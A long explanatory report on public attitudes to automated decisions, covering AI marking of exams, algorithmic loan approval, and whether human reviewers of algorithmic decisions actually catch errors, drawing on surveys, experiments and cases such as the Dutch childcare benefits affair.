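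The rule has not changed since. Ofqual (2024) set out its approach in a policy paper that it updated on 16 July 2026. The new summary puts more emphasis on efficiency, productivity and growth, but Ofqual's announcement described the regulatory approach as unchanged (reposted by BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children, as *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*). Earlier that month, Bauckham told a conference that AI was "not actually as good as you might think" at marking. He also said it was already cutting costs and increasing accuracy elsewhere in the qualifications system, Dyson reports in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*.

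Coursework has tested the rule more than exams have, because teachers mark coursework in schools. In November 2026, Amar Ujala's *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम*, an Indian newspaper report based on one in the Mail on Sunday, described anger at guidance that lets teachers use chatbots such as ChatGPT to help them mark coursework. The guidance came from the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the exam boards. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at a London private school, objected that teachers had no training in this and could use any chatbot they liked. The council replied that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking, according to *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*, an account on the news aggregator Head Topics.

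Nobody outside the classroom can easily tell whether a teacher has kept to this. A teacher who reads an essay, settles on a mark and then asks a chatbot for a second opinion can truthfully report that a teacher awarded the mark, but so can one who pastes the essay in and copies out the answer, like the benefits clerk who confirms every result without reading it. A board can keep records of how its own examiners work on screen, but it would have to rely on thousands of schools to report how their teachers use a chatbot.

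A board that cannot let software mark alone can still use it in several ways. If an examiner reviews every mark the software gives, the board saves no work, and the examiner may stay close to the software's mark. If examiners check only a sample and find a bad mark that nobody can explain, the board has to decide whether to have people re-mark every script. Using the software as a check avoids both problems, because the examiner marks first and the software only flags large differences.

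### What people think of AI marking

An older YouGov survey for Ofqual suggests that the public also prefers AI to check marking rather than do it. Tes reports that 26% of respondents would be happy for AI to mark GCSE and A-level exams, while 42% supported using it to check that marking was accurate. The survey probably dates from around early 2020, before most people had used a chatbot. The Tes report linked to news that Ofqual might use AI for marking, which Ofqual was researching at that time.

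The respondents included students, parents, teachers, universities, employers and the general public. Support for AI marking was highest among young people, at 36%. About six in ten teachers and 58% of headteachers were not happy with it. Teachers' opposition may reflect both knowledge and self-interest, since they know more than most people about marking and some also earn money as examiners.

A newer poll found similarly low support, though it asked about a different use. YouGov surveyed 2,221 UK adults, probably in 2025, for Cambridge University Press and Assessment, which owns an exam board. According to Schools Week's *Public divided over AI use in schools*, 62% opposed teachers using AI for marking and 27% supported it, but 59% supported its use for administrative tasks such as lesson planning. Women were more likely than men to oppose using AI to mark coursework (67% to 57%).

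The 27% is close to the older 26%, but the polls asked about different situations, so the similarity doesn't show that opinion has stayed the same. One question concerned exam boards and national exams, and the other concerned teachers and their own students. Some people may find it worse for a teacher to use AI because they expect the teacher to learn from reading the work, while others may find it better because the teacher knows the student and would notice an absurd mark. Neither poll compared AI with a slower or less consistent examiner, or included information on how often examiners disagree.

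Exam boards pay attention to these attitudes. Colin Hughes, then chief executive of the exam board AQA, claimed that software could check examiners' marking "pretty much tomorrow morning" and that only public confidence was stopping it. In *Only public confidence stopping us from using AI in marking, says AQA*, Booth quotes the chief regulator of the time as supporting this use of AI. The board was more cautious than its regulator, even though the public had been far more open to AI checking than to AI marking. Hughes compared this reluctance to that over driverless cars, which he thought people rejected despite their better safety record. The comparison works for checking, where an examiner can correct a false alarm, but is weaker for marking by AI alone, because nobody has yet shown that AI marks English exams better than examiners do.

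Undergraduates in the essay research mentioned earlier trusted marks less once they knew AI had produced them. Students who do badly might react differently if, like Choi and Chao's participants, they think AI is less likely to hold something against them. That belief should matter more for coursework marked by a teacher who the student thinks dislikes her than for a national exam, where the examiner has usually never met the student.

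### Machine scoring in American state tests

Some American states already let software score students' essays in public tests. Texas began using it for most written answers in its state tests in the 2023–24 school year. The Texas Education Agency expected people to score about a quarter of the answers, including those where the software gave a low confidence rating. The agency hoped to save more than $15 million a year on temporary scorers. Families can pay $50 to have an answer rescored, and get the money back if the score goes up.

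Rescoring of this kind is a poor guide to how often the software is wrong. People pay for it when a score looks too low, so the answers they submit contain more mistakes than average, and hardly anyone asks about a score that looks too high. To measure the error rate, the agency would have to rescore a random sample and publish the results, ideally alongside those for a sample first scored by human markers.

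In 2025, a primary school teacher in Massachusetts read her students' essays and noticed that the scores given by software didn't match them. The state's testing contractor traced the problem to a technical fault, rescored the essays and corrected about 1,400 scores across many school districts, a small share of all those the software had given. As a routine check, people had given about one in ten essays a second reading, but this had not caught the problem before the scores reached schools.

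The case can be used to argue for or against automated marking. When a software fault has a single cause, staff can find every essay it affected and correct them together. A tired examiner's mistakes are scattered through a pile of scripts, and a board may never find them. But a software fault can also spread to many districts before anyone notices, and in this case it took a person who knew what the essays deserved to notice it. If examiners and teachers stop marking regularly, fewer people will be able to spot such errors. Williamson lists this loss of expertise among the risks of AI marking.

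Marking mistakes in these tests also do less harm than at A level, at least in Massachusetts, where voters decided in 2024 that students would no longer have to pass the state test to graduate.

### Examiners disagree too

Supporters of AI marking point out that examiners are unreliable. Ofqual published estimates in 2018 of how often a student's grade matched the one senior examiners' marks would have produced. The grades matched about 96% of the time in maths, but only 56% in history and 52% in combined English language and literature.

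In maths, an answer is usually right or wrong, but two good examiners can reasonably give the same English essay 17 and 19. If the grade boundary is 18, the student's grade depends on who marks it. Senior examiners' marks provide a standard for comparison, but they are also judgements, so these figures do not mean that nearly half of English students got the wrong grade. Software that always gave the essay 17 would treat everyone alike, but its consistency would not prove that 17 was the right mark.

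e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues along these lines for a trade body whose members include technology companies. Human markers get tired and drift away from the standard, so the association thinks the right question is whether AI can make marking better, not whether it is perfect. It describes a project in which AI agreed with carefully checked human marks more than 91% of the time, across tens of thousands of answers.

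The argument is sound, but the 91% is hard to interpret. It might be excellent for essays and poor for one-word answers, and the association doesn't report how often human examiners reached the same standard on the same answers. The project also sent answers to people when the software was less confident. If the 91% excludes those answers, it covers only the ones the software was more confident about.

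Public reactions to marking errors may depend less on how large the errors are than on whether they are random or biased. Williamson describes several education researchers' idea that exams form part of a social contract, in which students agree to sit a standard test and employers and universities value the results in return. One of these researchers, Newton, argues that people accepted exams as an alternative to bribery and family connections, and therefore tolerate random errors, which show no favouritism, more readily than bias.

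In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, examiners give half the right mark, a quarter two marks too many and a quarter two too few, for an average error of one mark. Software gives 900 the right mark and the other 100 three marks too few, for an average error of 0.3. If those 100 all learned English as a second language, most people would probably consider the software less fair, despite its smaller average error. On Newton's account, they would also have less reason to respect the grades.

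Exam boards often divide a student's paper among several examiners, whose errors may partly cancel out, like the biases of Amsterdam's caseworkers, but a single model could repeat the same mistake on every answer. Language models also make random errors, which students may forgive less easily than examiners' errors. Van Reyk compared AI marking of coursework to a lottery, and a board would struggle to explain why it had used a model's first mark of 14 when a second attempt would have produced 16.

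Newton's theory explains why people might reject biased software, but not why they should accept how much human examiners currently disagree. If a marking error leaves a student one mark short of a university place, the student is no better off if the error was random. The public may tolerate unreliable marking partly because few people know how common it is. Exam boards could test this by publishing, next to each result, the chance that another examiner would have given a different grade, but they have little incentive to do so.

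Evidence that examiners disagree is also a stronger argument for using software to check their marks than for using it to replace them. If one examiner's judgement is unreliable, an obvious remedy is a second opinion, which software can provide cheaply. Checking would keep the expert judgement that students expect while catching some of the worst mistakes. It would do less about differences of two or three marks, which can change a grade but are too common for an exam board to investigate every time.

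To make a case for marking by software alone, a board could have senior examiners, ordinary examiners and software mark the same scripts independently, then compare the results for each type of question and each group of students. It would have to repeat this with new questions, because good results on one year's paper might not carry over to the next. Some objections would still remain. Bauckham thinks students can legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their work, and that people also need to be able to challenge a mark. Aloisi (2023), then AQA's head of research, had gone further in *AI and exam marking*, arguing that AI could not be a good marker even when its marks were accurate.

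## Approving loans

In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one American in ten would let AI make the final decision on loans, and the same was true of hiring and parole. A lender has to predict whether a borrower will repay, whereas an exam board can check a mark against the script. In other respects, loan decisions seem easier to automate with public consent than decisions on benefits or exam marks. Lenders have used credit scores for decades, a refused applicant can usually try elsewhere, and the decision depends on a number, the chance that the borrower will not repay.

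Automated lending is still unfamiliar to many people, although lenders have used it for a long time. In Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), only 38% of American adults thought financial companies had been using AI for a long time. About half (52%) believed that companies used it to approve and reject credit applications, and 16% thought they had had an automated credit decision themselves. The true share who have had one is probably much higher, since borrowers fill in the same web form whether or not a person reads it. Some respondents may also not think of an ordinary credit score as AI. People are unlikely to get used to a process they don't notice, so lending is better evidence about the effect of long use than about the effect of familiarity.

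### Two applicants with the same score

The lender described at the start earns £100 when a borrower repays and loses £900 when one defaults, so it refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 10%. Suppose Priya and Tom both apply. Both are freelancers who missed two payments three years ago and use most of their overdrafts. The lender has records of 100 past borrowers like them, of whom 12 defaulted. Its model therefore gives each applicant a 12% chance of default, and the software refuses both. (Real models usually combine weighted factors instead of counting similar people, but a 12% estimate should still mean that about 12 in 100 such borrowers default.)

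Priya has just signed a year-long contract, while Tom has lost his main client. The application form has no question about either. The table shows what the lender would find if it looked up which of the 100 past borrowers had a year-long contract.

| Past borrowers | Number | Defaults | Chance of default | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a contract, like Priya | 40 | 2 | 5% | £50 |
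| Without one, like Tom | 60 | 10 | 17% | −£67 |
| Everyone with this score | 100 | 12 | 12% | −£20 |

The estimate of 12% is right for the whole group but much too high for Priya. The lender also loses, because lending to the 40 people with contracts would earn it £2,000. That makes it worth paying up to £20 for each of the 100 applicants to find out who has a contract. If an employee's phone call costs £30, the lender does better to refuse everyone, including Priya. On a loan ten times the size, with gains and losses ten times as large, the same information would be worth £200 per applicant. Lenders therefore have more reason to pay for a conversation about a mortgage than about a store card.

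Lenders can also get the information more cheaply by adding a question to the form, or combine the two methods. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* describes a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. A model recommends whether to lend and on what terms, and a loan officer interviews the borrower briefly online before deciding.

Priya would be half right to complain that she is being penalized for the defaults of 12 strangers. Her own missed payments put her in the group, but the strangers' records determined how much those payments counted against her. A question about contracts would get her the loan, but the new estimate of 5% would also come from other people's records. She can more reasonably ask the lender to compare her with people who resemble her in ways that matter, and to give her a chance to point out what it missed.

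Priya's case is also hard to put right because a wrongful refusal leaves so little evidence. The lender finds out if it approves Tom and he defaults, but if it refuses Priya, it won't learn that she would have repaid unless it later sees how she handled a loan from someone else. When it trains its next model on the loans it made, she won't be in the data. Priya cannot prove that she would have repaid, whereas a student can point to a correct answer on the exam script and a Robodebt victim could produce a payslip.

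### What Americans want from lenders

Consumer Reports, a non-profit organisation that tests products and campaigns for consumers, commissioned its survey from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. NORC questioned 4,073 adults from a randomly recruited panel in September and October 2025. The questions included how comfortable they would be with AI in various situations.

| Use of AI | At least somewhat comfortable |
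|---|---|
| Finding the fastest way home in traffic | 80% |
| Flagging possible fraud and freezing accounts if needed | 62% |
| Setting a loan's interest rate from credit score, income and shopping patterns | 33% |
| Approving or denying mortgage applications | 20% |

People see fraud detection and mortgage approval very differently even though both rely on an estimated probability, so the use of numbers doesn't explain the difference. Freezing an account can hurt the customer too, for example by leaving them unable to pay for groceries. But the freeze protects the customer's money, and the bank can lift it with a phone call. A mortgage refusal protects the bank, and the applicant may lose a house because of it.

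Of people who believed they had experienced an automated credit decision, 37% were positive about it, 34% were negative and the rest had no opinion. These figures combine approved and refused applicants, who may have felt very differently. Negative answers were not a majority for any of the seven kinds of encounter the report lists, although its summary claims that most people who knowingly encountered AI in financial services had negative experiences.

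When asked to choose up to three main benefits of AI in financial services, 41% of respondents picked faster decisions, but only 18% had named speed among the improvements they most wanted. Lenders that advertise quick answers are therefore promoting something few people named as a priority, though speed may matter more to applicants facing a deadline. Lower costs were a priority for 44% and an expected benefit for 34%. Only 11% expected AI to give more people access to credit. The most common worry was errors introduced by AI (45%), and 28% worried about decisions that are hard to understand or challenge.

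In May 2024, 39% of 2,022 adults said they would be very uncomfortable with banks using AI or algorithms to decide whether they qualified for a loan, according to Consumer Reports' *Many Americans concerned about AI, algorithms*. The digital rights group EFF puts the total who were uncomfortable at about two-thirds. In 2025, 46% were very uncomfortable with AI approving or denying mortgages, and about 80% were uncomfortable to some degree.

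The rise doesn't show that opposition grew. A mortgage is a much bigger commitment than many loans, and the wording "approves or denies" leaves less room for a bank employee to decide than wording about checking whether someone qualifies. The 2025 percentages also leave out people who said the situation didn't apply to them. Older Americans were more uncomfortable about loans than younger ones in 2024, according to Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions*, but there were no notable demographic differences in 2025.

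Trust was only slightly higher when AI was limited to an advisory role. In 2025, 39% of respondents at least somewhat trusted financial companies to use AI responsibly in evaluating applications "to help decide", and 35% trusted them to use it in making the decisions. Since the question was about the companies, much of the distrust may concern how lenders would use AI in any role.

Most respondents wanted rights over AI decisions, but only about half wanted a human to review a wrong one. About three quarters (77%) said consumers should be able to opt out of AI decisions on major financial matters such as loans, and 92% wanted companies to tell them when AI is involved. If an AI system wrongly denied them a loan or charged them a fee, 48% would want a human to review the decision and 47% would want a clear explanation of what went wrong. Respondents could select as many remedies as they liked,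 so choosing another remedy did not prevent them from asking for human review.

The survey also asked what information people would want after a refusal. For a decision made using AI, 63% wanted a list of all the factors and how much each mattered, compared with 61% for a decision made by people. Borrowers seem to want reasons for a refusal whether or not the lender used AI.

### Choosing between a manager and an algorithm

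Polls like these leave people to guess how often software and bank employees make mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) gave participants hypothetical error rates. Each of 4,240 Americans compared 10 pairs of imaginary decision-makers on bank loans. For each decision-maker, they saw randomly varied figures for the percentage of its borrowers who defaulted and the percentages of white and minority applicants it wrongly refused. About a third of participants compared a human bank manager with an algorithm in all 10 pairs.

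These participants chose the manager about 52% of the time and the algorithm about 48%, a gap of 4.3 points. Going by the published effects, the algorithm would have closed that gap if its default rate had been about one percentage point lower. This preference for people is much weaker than the polls suggest. However, participants could not choose to have both the manager and the algorithm, and they were judging a bank's decisions from the outside. The introduction described unpaid loans as a cost to society, and participants gave the default rate more weight than either kind of wrongful refusal, though loan applicants might do the opposite.

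The average also combines groups with opposite preferences. The 38% of participants who believed that real-world algorithms are both fairer than people and better at avoiding defaults chose the algorithm 54% of the time. The 30% who believed the opposite chose the manager 59% of the time. The performance figures shown to participants favoured neither on average, so participants either didn't fully believe the figures or were thinking of something the figures left out, such as the chance to explain themselves.

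### Reactions to approval and refusal

Yalcin, a marketing researcher, and three colleagues tested whether customers accept automation until it turns them down, in ten studies published in 2022. They randomly told participants that either an algorithm or an employee had evaluated them, in settings such as loan and membership applications (Rotterdam School of Management, 2022). MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?* reports that most managers the researchers surveyed expected customers to react worse to a refusal if it came from an algorithm, but expected little difference for approvals.

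Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms* reports that participants reacted more positively when a person approved their application than when an algorithm did, but were equally unhappy with a refusal from either. It doesn't say how large the difference was for approvals, so it may be too small to matter much to a bank.

The researchers attribute the pattern to how people protect their self-esteem. An applicant approved by an employee can take the decision as recognition of her good record or her value as a customer, which is harder when software made it. Applicants who are refused look for an outside cause, and they can blame either an employee or the software.

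In one of the studies, everyone's application to a country club succeeded. Participants felt better about the club when a real person called Sam had approved them than when a robot had, but they felt about as good when the approval came from an algorithm with a cartoon face and the name Sam. A cartoon face doesn't enable an algorithm to bend a rule or understand an applicant's circumstances, so the warmth can't have come from a belief in human judgement and may have been little more than politeness towards someone with a name.

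Choi and Chao's workplace experiments come closest to repeating this work, though they measured fairness instead of feelings about a company. Participants saw AI as fairer than a person only after bad news. The researchers attributed this to people looking closely at who made a decision only when it goes against them. The two sets of experiments had different results for approvals, but neither showed that automation makes a refusal feel worse.

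People's dislike of automation is probably not limited to decisions that go against them, since the gap between their reactions to software and to employees was not widest after refusals. But a customer who is slightly less pleased with an automated approval hasn't necessarily objected to it, and a decision about country club membership is a poor stand-in for one about a loan that covers the rent. The findings are compatible with the strong support for a right to human help in the Johns Hopkins poll, because a refused borrower may be no angrier at software than at an employee and still want to talk to someone who can change the answer.

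### What explanations do

In *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?*, Xu and Qi found that bank customers generally preferred human loan officers, whom they saw as more humane and trustworthy. Customers were more willing to accept an algorithm when they found its process easier to understand, so lenders might hope to win people over by explaining how their software works.

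An explanation can make people more confident without making them better at spotting mistakes. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the FCA, tested this with 8,860 UK adults recruited through Prolific. Each participant read about five credit applications, imagined being the applicant, and accepted or challenged the result. They knew that the algorithm could make errors, and earned money for each correct answer. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data about the applicant, and others because its reasoning was flawed, for example because it ignored a relevant fact. The researchers gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation at random:

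- all the data available to the algorithm
- only the factors that were important to the decision
- parts of both
- parts of both, plus the exact rule that the algorithm applied

Participants who received more information about how the algorithm worked felt more confident judging its decisions but were on average worse at it. A simple list of data worked best overall. It helped people challenge flawed reasoning but made them worse at noticing incorrect data.

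Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Extra information may make the error harder to notice, or it may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule was sensible. Priya could make the second mistake. If the lender told her that it refuses anyone above 10% and that her estimate was 12%, she could confirm that 12 is more than 10 and give up. If it listed the data it held on her, she might notice that her contract was missing.

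The experiment used a simplified algorithm and counted a decision as correct if it matched the researchers' predictions of who would fall behind on payments. Real applicants also know their own finances better than those of an imaginary person. The result is still awkward for lenders and regulators, because most Americans asked for a list of factors with the weight of each, which resembles the kind of explanation that raised confidence and worsened judgement. Greater acceptance would be a bad sign if explanations made borrowers more willing to accept decisions they should challenge.

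### Bias in officers and in models

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, many British respondents hoped that AI would reduce discrimination in lending. Americans are less sure. When Consumer Reports asked them directly, 26% thought that financial companies' use of AI would increase discrimination, 18% thought it would reduce it, and 39% didn't know. But when respondents picked the biggest benefits and risks from lists, more chose reduced bias as a benefit (23%) than increased bias as a risk (16%). Three quarters said they were at least somewhat concerned about unfair treatment.

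The World Economic Forum's *Should credit checks be automated?* (2014) describes officers at one lender who varied in how much they lent and how well their loans performed. It discusses attitudes to risk, ability and overconfidence as possible explanations. Such differences make an applicant's result depend on which officer handles the application, but they don't necessarily favour any group.

Bias can also arise without anyone disliking a group of applicants. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a high-cost British lender and modelled what happens when a company rewards loan examiners for a short-term outcome instead of long-term profit. Examiners then turn down applicants who are short of ready cash, even if lending to them would be profitable in the long run. Replacing the examiners with software would not solve this if the lender trained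 the software to predict the same short-term outcome.

Some of the best evidence in favour of automation comes from a Peruvian bank. *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026) analyses 1,883 small businesses that applied for loans in 2012 and 2013. Their owners took a test on a tablet. The bank automatically offered loans to those who scored above a threshold, and the score determined the size of the loan. It sent the rest to a loan officer, who visited the business. People just above and just below the threshold should be very similar, so the researchers compared men and women within that band.

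Below the threshold, where officers decided, women were as likely as men to be offered a loan but 18% less likely to take one out, and those who borrowed received 61% less. The researchers infer that officers offered women worse terms. Above the threshold, they found no significant difference between men and women and no sign that more borrowers defaulted. Only 304 applicants took a loan from the bank itself, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

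This bank used software only to approve loans. Low scorers still saw an officer, so nobody lost a loan because of the test alone, and the study can't show whether automatic refusals would be fair. The test measured personality, integrity and intelligence, partly by how many digits people could remember. A shopkeeper might feel insulted if a bank judged her by her memory for numbers, even if the test treats men and women alike. In the Consumer Reports survey, 40% of Americans were not comfortable with AI using any of the listed kinds of data for decisions such as loans, but the list included browser history and left out past repayments, the most obvious data for a lender to use.

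Results from the United States are mixed. Arraiz and colleagues cite two studies in which less human involvement reduced discrimination against racial minorities, and two in which lenders that relied on algorithms discriminated as much as others. They suggest that the Peruvian test may have done well because it did not rely on a bank's past decisions. An older American study, *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores and Judgmental Review*, found that strictly applying a bank's own scoring model led to more refusals of people on low to moderate incomes than using either human judgement or a credit bureau's score. The extra refusals would be unfair if those applicants would have repaid.

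Local loan officers may also notice things that a distant lender misses. UCLA Anderson Review reports research by Jiang, Lee and Maingi in which having a local loan officer raised approval rates by 0.64 percentage points for house purchases and 2.86 points for refinancing, apparently without greater risk to lenders. The research compared local with distant processing, so it is stronger evidence for the value of local knowledge than against software.

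People do not seem to judge bias mainly by results. In Bansak and Paulson's loan experiment, 24% of participants called fairness between racial groups their top priority, but the gap between the groups had little effect on their choices. Cutting wrongful refusals of minority applicants by a point mattered more than four times as much as narrowing the gap by a point. In an experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, participants divided money between two bankers, one of whose banks used an algorithm to approve loans. They took twice as much from that banker when the algorithm used information that could hint at an applicant's sex or ethnicity, such as postcode or salary. But salary also helps predict whether someone can repay, so a lender that dropped it to look fairer might make more mistakes about all applicants.

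### Whether borrowers accept what they use

Millions of people borrow from lenders that use automated scores, but this shows that they accept the scores only if they know that software decides and have a real alternative on similar terms. Many don't know, as the 16% figure suggests. Some may also lack an alternative, such as a freelancer whom three banks have refused because of the same bought-in score and whom only an expensive lender will accept. If that lender also uses software, her application doesn't show that she accepts automated decisions, because she may apply only out of a pressing need for money.

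Even a borrower with many lenders to choose from may pick an automated one because it is cheaper. She accepts automated decisions only in the sense that she prefers them to paying more.

An option to refuse automation would give better evidence of acceptance, and 53% of respondents in the Consumer Reports survey said it would increase their trust. Applicants would have to be able to use it without being penalised, which would be difficult to ensure. People who expect a low score have the most reason to ask for a loan officer, so lenders would soon notice that those who opt out default more often. Lenders could then treat the request as a sign of risk and charge those applicants more, and applicants with nothing to hide would stay with the software to avoid suspicion. The choice experiment suggested earlier would therefore need a rule that stops lenders from penalising anyone who chooses an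 officer.

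## Whether a human reviewer changes acceptance and outcomes

Lenders, benefit agencies and exam boards that don't want to offer people a choice could keep the software for everyone and have an employee check its decisions. In the United States, keeping a "human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

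A human reviewer could make people more willing to accept a decision and make the decision more likely to be right, but either effect can occur without the other. An official's signature may reassure a claimant even if the official never read her file, and a careful reviewer may correct mistakes that claimants never hear about.

### Experiments on acceptance

In an online experiment published in 2021, Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo found that people trusted AI that draws up nursing care plans in Japan more when they were assured that humans were still involved in the decisions. However, trust is not the same as acceptance, and people may feel differently about a care plan than about being refused a benefit or loan.

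Giving officials a larger role made only a small difference to people's choices in a British experiment. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked 2,143 UK adults in December 2019 to choose between two imaginary systems for issuing permits, five times for work visas and five times for parking permits. For some participants, parking permits depended on where applicants lived, which left officials little discretion, while for the rest the permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot.

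Every system combined an official with an algorithm. The researchers randomly varied each system's features, including how much of the decision the official made. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the chance that participants would choose a system.

| Change to the system | Work visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official's share of the decision rises from none to 25% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
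| From none to 50% | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| From none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Applicants lose the chance to appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |

Of the nine figures for officials, only the 4-point gain for visas at a 75% share is statistically significant. Making the algorithm four or five percentage points more accurate produces a gain of about the same size. A larger role for officials didn't make participants noticeably more forgiving of inaccurate software, although the researchers had expected it to.

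For permits based on need, participants showed no clear preference for giving the official a large share, perhaps because they worried about favouritism. If people want an official because officials can make allowances, the share should have mattered most for these permits. Preferences also differed between people in ways the average doesn't show. Those who would rather deal with staff than use an app chose visa systems 54% of the time when the official had a 75% share and 47% when the official had none, while keen app users were indifferent.

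Participants could not choose a system without AI, and it is hard to picture what making 75% of a decision involves. Even at the lowest level of human involvement, an administrator processed the application while the algorithm made the whole decision. The experiment therefore shows the effect of giving an administrator more influence, but not the effect of adding one with no influence, because every system included an administrator.

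For loans, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) found that human review had no effect. Its 267 participants read about Kim, whose application for a home or holiday loan a bank had refused. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained the refusal, whether Kim could contest it, and whether an employee checked the algorithm's low-confidence decisions.

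Participants then rated how fair the process was. The chance to contest the refusal accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained, while the employee accounted for less than 1%. The researchers calculated that their data were about seven times as likely if the employee had no effect as if he had one. The study was large enough to detect a moderate effect, but it could have missed one as small as the effect for visas.

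Participants had little reason to give the bank credit for an employee who might never have seen Kim's file. But Yurrita and colleagues also describe a study by Wang and others in which a person supervised every decision, and that study also found no sign that people considered the process fairer. In Kim's case, participants rated the process slightly lower for consistency and lack of bias when an employee was involved, although this analysis was exploratory. Yet 75 of the 267 participants asked in their comments for more human involvement, whether or not their version of the case already included some.

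These results look weak beside the polls and beside the German experiment by Kern and colleagues, in which people considered decisions by a program alone the least fair. In the German experiment, employees made the decision themselves after seeing the program's recommendation, while the bank in Kim's study used an employee only to check the program's decisions. People may value having a person make the decision more than having a person check it.

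The wording of the question matters too. Baumann and colleagues asked Swiss respondents to choose between arrangements that differed only in the roles of the person and the software, whereas respondents in the permit experiment also had to weigh price and accuracy. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the loan study's researchers, goes beyond whether a person is present and studies how different combinations of decision-makers affect perceived fairness.

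### Why reviewers miss errors

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that these policies assume people can do this well, when most of the evidence suggests they can't. He also argued that such policies make faulty systems seem safe enough to use. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

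Part of that evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A high rate of agreement with the software doesn't prove this bias, so researchers have to create cases in which the software is wrong and the person can find out.

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Participants who had it missed events it failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice when instruments they knew to be accurate showed it was wrong. Participants without it did better at monitoring. The task is very different from reviewing benefits claims, but a reviewer who checks only what the software flags can make the same kind of mistake.

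Officials don't always defer to software, though. In 2023, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, comparing how closely people followed identical predictions from an algorithm and a human expert. They found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suspect they were more alert because they took part shortly after the childcare benefits affair, a scandal over discrimination by the Dutch tax authority.

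Kentucky gave judges a default bail recommendation based on a risk score. Albright found that, among defendants with moderate scores, judges departed from the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

Automation bias leads reviewers to change too few results, and following the software's advice selectively leads them to change the wrong ones. Urging staff to overrule the software more often may therefore reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

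### When review works

Some reviewers do catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania where staff saw a risk score for each call. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

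These staff could compare the score with what the caller had said and with the family's records, which they could look up. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it can't check the software in this way. The results also contradict the strongest reading of Green's argument, that people can't oversee algorithms at all, but they don't meet his demand that each agency show its own oversight arrangement works.

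A broader 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combined the results of 106 experiments, supports this cautious view. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to bring gains when people alone outperformed the AI, and losses when the AI alone outperformed people. This suggests that a reviewer is more likely to make decisions worse when the software is already more accurate than the reviewer.

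Human review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. If *e* is the share of cases the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that she corrects, and *f* the share of correct results that she wrongly changes, this condition is *ce* > *f*(1 − *e*).

Suppose the software gets 50 cases in 1,000 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60% of these removes 30 errors. If she also wrongly changes 4% of the 950 correct results, she adds 38 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 58. To break even, she could wrongly change at most about 3% of the correct results. If better software made only 10 errors in 1,000 and she still corrected 60% of them, the limit would be about 0.6%.

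This counts every error equally, which an agency may not want to do. If most of the 30 errors she removed were wrongful refusals and most of the 38 she added were small overpayments, claimants would be better off with her reviewing decisions. An agency that values review for this reason could let her turn refusals into approvals but not approvals into refusals.

### Dutch staff who did not know why a file was flagged

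Staff checked files in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, but they lacked at least some of what meaningful review requires: information, time, competence and authority.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which pays the benefit, used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the staff received no information about why an application had scored high.

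Staff could still read the application, but they could not tell whether a high score was due to an implausible number of childcare hours or to the applicant's nationality, so they could not disregard a bad reason. Telling reviewers only that a file is risky also encourages them to look for faults. If 30 in 100 ordinary files contain a small mistake, a diligent reviewer would find mistakes in about 30 of every 100 flagged files even if the model had picked them at random, and each would look like a success for the model.

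For years, the authority often demanded the whole benefit back from parents who had failed to pay or document only part of their childcare costs, so small mistakes could be ruinous. Knowing exactly why the model had flagged a family would have helped staff to spot discrimination, but it would not have helped them to spare a family that had made a minor mistake, because they would still have worked under that policy.

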